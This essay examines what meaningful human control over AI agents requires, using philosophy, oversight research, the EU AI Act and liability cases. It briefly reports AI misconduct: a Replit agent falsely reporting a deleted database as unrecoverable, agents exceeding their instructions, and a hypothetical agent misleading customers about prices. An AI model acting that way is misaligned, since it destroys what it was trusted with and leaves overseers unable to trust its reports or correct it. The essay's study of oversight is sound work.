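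The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue on philosophical grounds that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls nothing important. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

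Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and would behave differently if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it gave the right answers but would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

A refund agent could have the same fault. Suppose it approves refunds for customers who write long, polite messages, and most customers with a good claim happen to write that way. The results look fine, but the agent isn't responding to the shopkeeper's reason for giving refunds, which is that the lamp arrived broken. She can test this by sending it a long, polite message about a lamp that arrived intact.

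The reasons can come from people other than the supervisor. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, even if its passenger would rather speed. A system can also track reasons and still be bad. If an owner wants her agent to overcharge customers and it does, she has control over it and deserves the blame.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

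The name comes from tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a shopkeeper who was asleep when an agent emptied the account may be responsible for going to bed without setting a spending cap.

The tracing condition requires one person both to understand the system's limits and to accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. An automated shop could easily have the same gap. The engineers who built the agent know its weaknesses but don't feel answerable for the shop, while the owner knows she is answerable but overestimates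 the agent because she relies on its sales page.

People can also control a system indirectly and ahead of time by changing its surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. A shopkeeper whose agent can't recognise a forged invoice could let it pay only suppliers she has already approved. Turning the two conditions into engineering requirements is harder. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio attempt this for one of them, tracking, in cars that switch between human and automated driving.

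### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the supervisor, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look at the whole chain of people around a system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a supervisor can do this only if she meets all four of these conditions:

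| Condition | What it requires | How a shopkeeper could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can do something that makes a relevant difference | Her stop button leaves the sub-agents running |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, her options and their effects | The daily summary leaves out refunds |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it through | She is too tired to read what she approves |
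| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests | She profits from a misleading price and leaves it up |

A supervisor who can stop a factory only by halting the whole production line has an unattractive option but still has causal power, unless the stop button is broken. Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

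They say that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A business therefore can't make someone responsible just by giving her the title of supervisor. If she had no way to know about a fault, it isn't fair to blame her for letting it continue, unless she was responsible for her own ignorance.

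A supervisor without a real choice may not feel responsible for the outcome. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A supervisor who feels no link to an outcome has less reason to try to prevent it, though they may still be responsible for it.

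Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflicts. For example, a personnel manager has to guard against unfair hiring while inviting only the candidates who look strongest. Nearly every sole owner has a similar conflict, because she supervises her agents partly on behalf of her customers but keeps the money if those customers overpay.

### Control over goals, limits and outcomes

A company's directors choose its goals, approve its budget, appoint its managers and judge the results, and shareholders do even less. Few people would say that the directors have lost control because they don't read every email. On this view, an owner who supervises her agents the way directors supervise a company has all the control she needs.

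There is a good case that owners can keep meaningful control by setting limits in advance. Blycha and colleagues compare the owner to someone who decides in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those settings is fairly attributed to that person, even if a computer makes it in a millisecond. They add that the law has long allowed employers to control large workforces by delegating authority of a defined scope. Setting limits also suits human attention, because the owner can make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones.

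Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of this argument. They discuss a proposal that commanders could control autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures before deployment, without approving each attack. They agree that such distant control is possible, but doubt that the procedures would give commanders enough understanding of what the weapons can do.

The comparison with a board also leaves out that directors can know so little because they rely on employees whom they can question, dismiss and, in serious cases, sue. A shopkeeper can question an agent too, but its answer may be false, like that of the Replit agent that wrongly reported a deleted database as unrecoverable. An employee who lies about something so important risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit, but an agent has no salary or savings to lose. If the owner replaces it with another copy of the same model,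 the new copy will probably have the same fault.

Employees can also be personally liable for breaking the law, which gives them a reason to refuse a bad order or report a colleague. Managers and auditors work between the directors and the daily work and have their own reputations to protect, but a sole owner with 20 agents has nobody in that position.

In other respects, agents are easier to govern than staff. An owner can test an agent on a hundred invented invoices before it starts, log every payment it makes, and enforce a payment cap that the agent can't get around by persuasion. If the owner uses them, these tools can provide some of the control that a board gets from the threat of dismissal.

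Boards also have to monitor risks, not just set goals. Blycha and colleagues cite Australian law, which requires directors to take reasonable steps to inform themselves and maintain systems that report material risks to the board. They also cite *Marchand v Barnhill*, a 2019 decision in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. The court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

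Shareholders are a poor model for the owner. They can leave decisions to the board partly because they normally risk only what they invested, whereas an owner who trades in her own name can lose her house.

Controlling goals and limits is therefore enough when the owner can see and correct the results in time, using information that doesn't come only from the agents. This is true of much of a shop's stock and pricing, but not of a promise made in a private email.

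### Supervisors who take the blame

Another view is that many human supervisors have little real control. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. In a typical case, a judge sees a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial and decides whether to follow it.

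Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies require, and the policies rarely cite evidence that they can. Second, requiring a human makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable to use, and lets vendors and agencies shift accountability for the harm it causes onto lower-level staff. A nominal supervisor can therefore be worse than none, because without one the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

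In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

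The Tempe crash only partly fits this description, because investigators faulted both the employee, for not watching the road, and Uber, for the conditions she worked in.

Small businesses could have moral crumple zones too. A Polsia customer, for example, is responsible for a business whose agents she didn't design and may rarely see at work. An employee who has to approve an agent's payments faster than anyone could read them is in an even weaker position. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users. Developers tell users to double-check the work but give them almost no means of doing it well.

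Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. His evidence therefore counts against relying on approvals, but applies much less to spending caps, random checks or the power to switch a system off. The research is also more mixed than Green suggests, since Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did catch automated systems' mistakes.

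Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit this to public review. He does not want governments to remove people or ban algorithms. A business owner could gather similar evidence by testing an employee with planted faults before relying on that person to approve payments.

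A sole owner also differs from the operators Elish describes because she chose the agents, decided how closely to watch them and keeps the profit. If she skipped the checks to save money, it is reasonable to blame her for the result.

### Control as a matter of degree

Sterz and colleagues treat a supervisor's effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the situation determines how much is enough. Reading a summary each morning may give an owner enough control over product descriptions but far too little over payments. Her control depends on the time she has to act, the information she gets, her authority to change things and how much other work she has.

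A supervisor needs information, time and the power to intervene, and more of one often can't make up for too little of another. Suppose a shopkeeper's payment agent prepares 60 payments at nine o'clock and sends them at ten. She has full records and can cancel any payment, but each takes two minutes to check, so she can check only 30 before they are sent. A better cancel button would not help her check the rest. She could check all 60 if the agent sent them at eleven, or she could keep the ten o'clock deadline if software matched 40 of them to signed delivery notes and left her the other 20.

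Supervisors can also lose some control while keeping all their authority. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, when an agent is opaque, adapts or delegates to other agents, the operator understands it less well, has less time to intervene and has more work to do. The paper treats the ability to supervise as a property of the operator and the system together, so a business can't establish it by testing the agent alone. An owner who doubles the number of her agents may need to test again whether she can supervise them.

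Liu and Xu suggest matching AI's authority to the level of risk. AI could decide routine, low-risk matters alone, make suggestions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions when the risk is high. This is sensible, but the owner must still decide which risks are high, and she may be inclined to classify too few that way because it saves her time.

The main weakness of treating control as a matter of degree is that any business can claim to have some. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. An owner can partly solve this by deciding beforehand what she must be able to do, such as stop any wrong payment above $500 before it leaves the bank, and then testing whether she does it. With a standard like that, treating control as a matter of degree seems the most useful view. It explains why a person who approves everything may have no control, even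 though a board can control a company without reading its emails.

### Three supervisors compared

The conditions give different results for a robotaxi company's remote assistant, a trading firm with hard limits, and a sole owner who reads her agents' summary each morning:

| Condition | Remote assistant | Trading firm | Sole owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Probably met for most traffic rules, but hard for outsiders to verify | Met for the firm's losses, less so for harm to the market | Met only for reasons that the agents follow reliably |
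| Tracing | Not met by the assistant, possibly by others at the company | Met if someone accountable understands the software | Half met, because she is answerable but may not understand the agents |
| Causal power | Partial | Met if the limits block orders | Met for tomorrow's actions, not for yesterday's payments |
| Epistemic access | Partial | Good for total exposure, poor for causes | Not met |
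| Self-control | Usually met | Mostly unnecessary for the limits themselves | Met |
| Fitting intentions | Probably met | Doubtful if the traders choose the limits | Mixed |

A Waymo assistant can only advise cars that request help, which limits both what she can change and what she knows. She is responsible for a wrong answer, as in the school bus case, but not for how the fleet drives. Treating her as the person in control would make her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

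Someone else at the company may well understand the fleet and accept responsibility for it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. Outsiders can't verify much of this while companies refuse to say how often their staff intervene.

A limit that blocks orders lets the trading firm control how much it can lose even when nobody understands the fault. This is the firm's strongest area and the assistant's weakest. Knight Capital lacked this control because its limit did not block orders.

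Hard limits help the firm itself survive, but they protect other investors only if they are tight enough, and Merrill Lynch's were not. The American rule on market access requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year, so at least one person knows that she will have to answer for them, though her signature doesn't show that she understands the software.

The owner's self-control is strongest, because she reads calmly and without interruption. Her knowledge is weakest, because the agents wrote the summary and may have omitted or invented something. Even an accurate summary comes too late to recover money sent to a stranger at three in the morning. Her intentions are mixed, because other people may bear most of the harm.

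She could have meaningful control over payments without spending much more time on them. She would hold each night's payments until ten, read the bank's list instead of the agents' summary, and keep an enforced cap in case she missed something. She would also have to test the agents to learn what they get wrong. None of this would give her control over emails the agents had already sent.

### What the EU AI Act asks

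Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the five things that the people assigned to this work must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
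- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

None of these requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 mainly concerns the company that provides the system. Article 26 requires the business that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

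The list covers causal power and knowledge fairly well. It barely addresses intentions, because the law mainly regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues criticise it for mixing precise demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. It also includes the system's output but not its input, which a supervisor may need just as much. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

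Most business agents probably fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

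Those areas include employment, but not refunds, stock or candle prices. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore probably be high-risk, as would one that hired and dismissed staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell their systems there or if people there use the output.

Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents at all, because agents are meant to work largely without people. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each company in the chain has a clear role.

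Other laws still apply to an agent that Article 14 doesn't cover. For example, Green notes that EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". An agent that refuses customers credit might fall under that restriction.

### Who is liable for an agent's promises and losses

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. According to another page on the same website, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the discount.

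In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a shop whose agent promises a refund. Because the chatbot only gave information, the case leaves open what happens when an agent signs a contract or sends money.

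An AI agent is not a legal person, so anyone who suffers a loss because of it has to sue a person or a company, often the business that used it. A negligence claim usually depends on whether that business took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues argue that an owner could not defend herself by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Their argument relies on older negligence cases that did not involve AI agents, so a court might not accept all of it.

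The company that made the AI agent may also be liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, an American court in 2024 let a claim proceed that a seller of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the claim was right.

A public body's automated letter may not count as a decision. In the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter did not record one, because an authorised officer has to reach a decision by a mental process. A customer who relies on a shop's chatbot may therefore have a stronger claim than a taxpayer who relies on an automated letter.

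Liability doesn't show that anyone had meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Air Canada had to pay whether or not anyone there could have foreseen what the chatbot would say. An owner can owe money for a promise her agents made without her knowledge, so she has one more reason to limit what they can promise.

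### Building legal limits into agents

Blycha and colleagues propose building legal limits into the agents' working environment, because agents act too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to follow. Their November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would use an independent registry to link each agent to an identified person or company. That person or company would approve digital legal documents that state what the agent may do. Before each significant action, software would check the documents and allow the action, deny it, forward it or escalate it.

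The person would handle only escalations. If too many arrived, the software would narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver. Each sub-agent's credentials would derive from those of the agent that created it, so the owner could cut off a whole group at once. An AI component could learn from her past decisions, but it could only tighten an agent's limits.

Technology companies are building related controls without the legal part. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a safety platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and lets staff use Slack to approve its requests for more access. Blycha and colleagues object that this approval changes what the agent can reach but doesn't establish whether the staff member had the authority to give it, or whether another company can rely on the result.

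Their architecture would strengthen causal power, since the limits apply before the agent acts, and would help with tracing by naming someone who must answer for the agent. It would do less for tracking. For example, they discuss an agent that stays under its spending ceiling and deals only with approved parties, but raises profits by misleading customers about prices. To catch this, they would have another AI system compare each action with a written standard, but that system could make the same mistakes as other AI reviewers.

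Blycha and colleagues have not tested the architecture, but they plan to run simulations to measure how much it would help. It would need governments to set up registries and businesses to turn away unregistered agents. Even then, it could not stop someone from running an unregistered model on private hardware.

They also acknowledge that it can't ensure the quality of a person's judgement. It would record each approval under a name, so that someone who approves without reading could be identified later. That might make people more careful, but it might also produce the crumple zone that Elish describes, because the record would show who approved a request but not whether she had any chance to understand it. A fairer record would also show what information she had, how long she had to decide and how many other requests were waiting.
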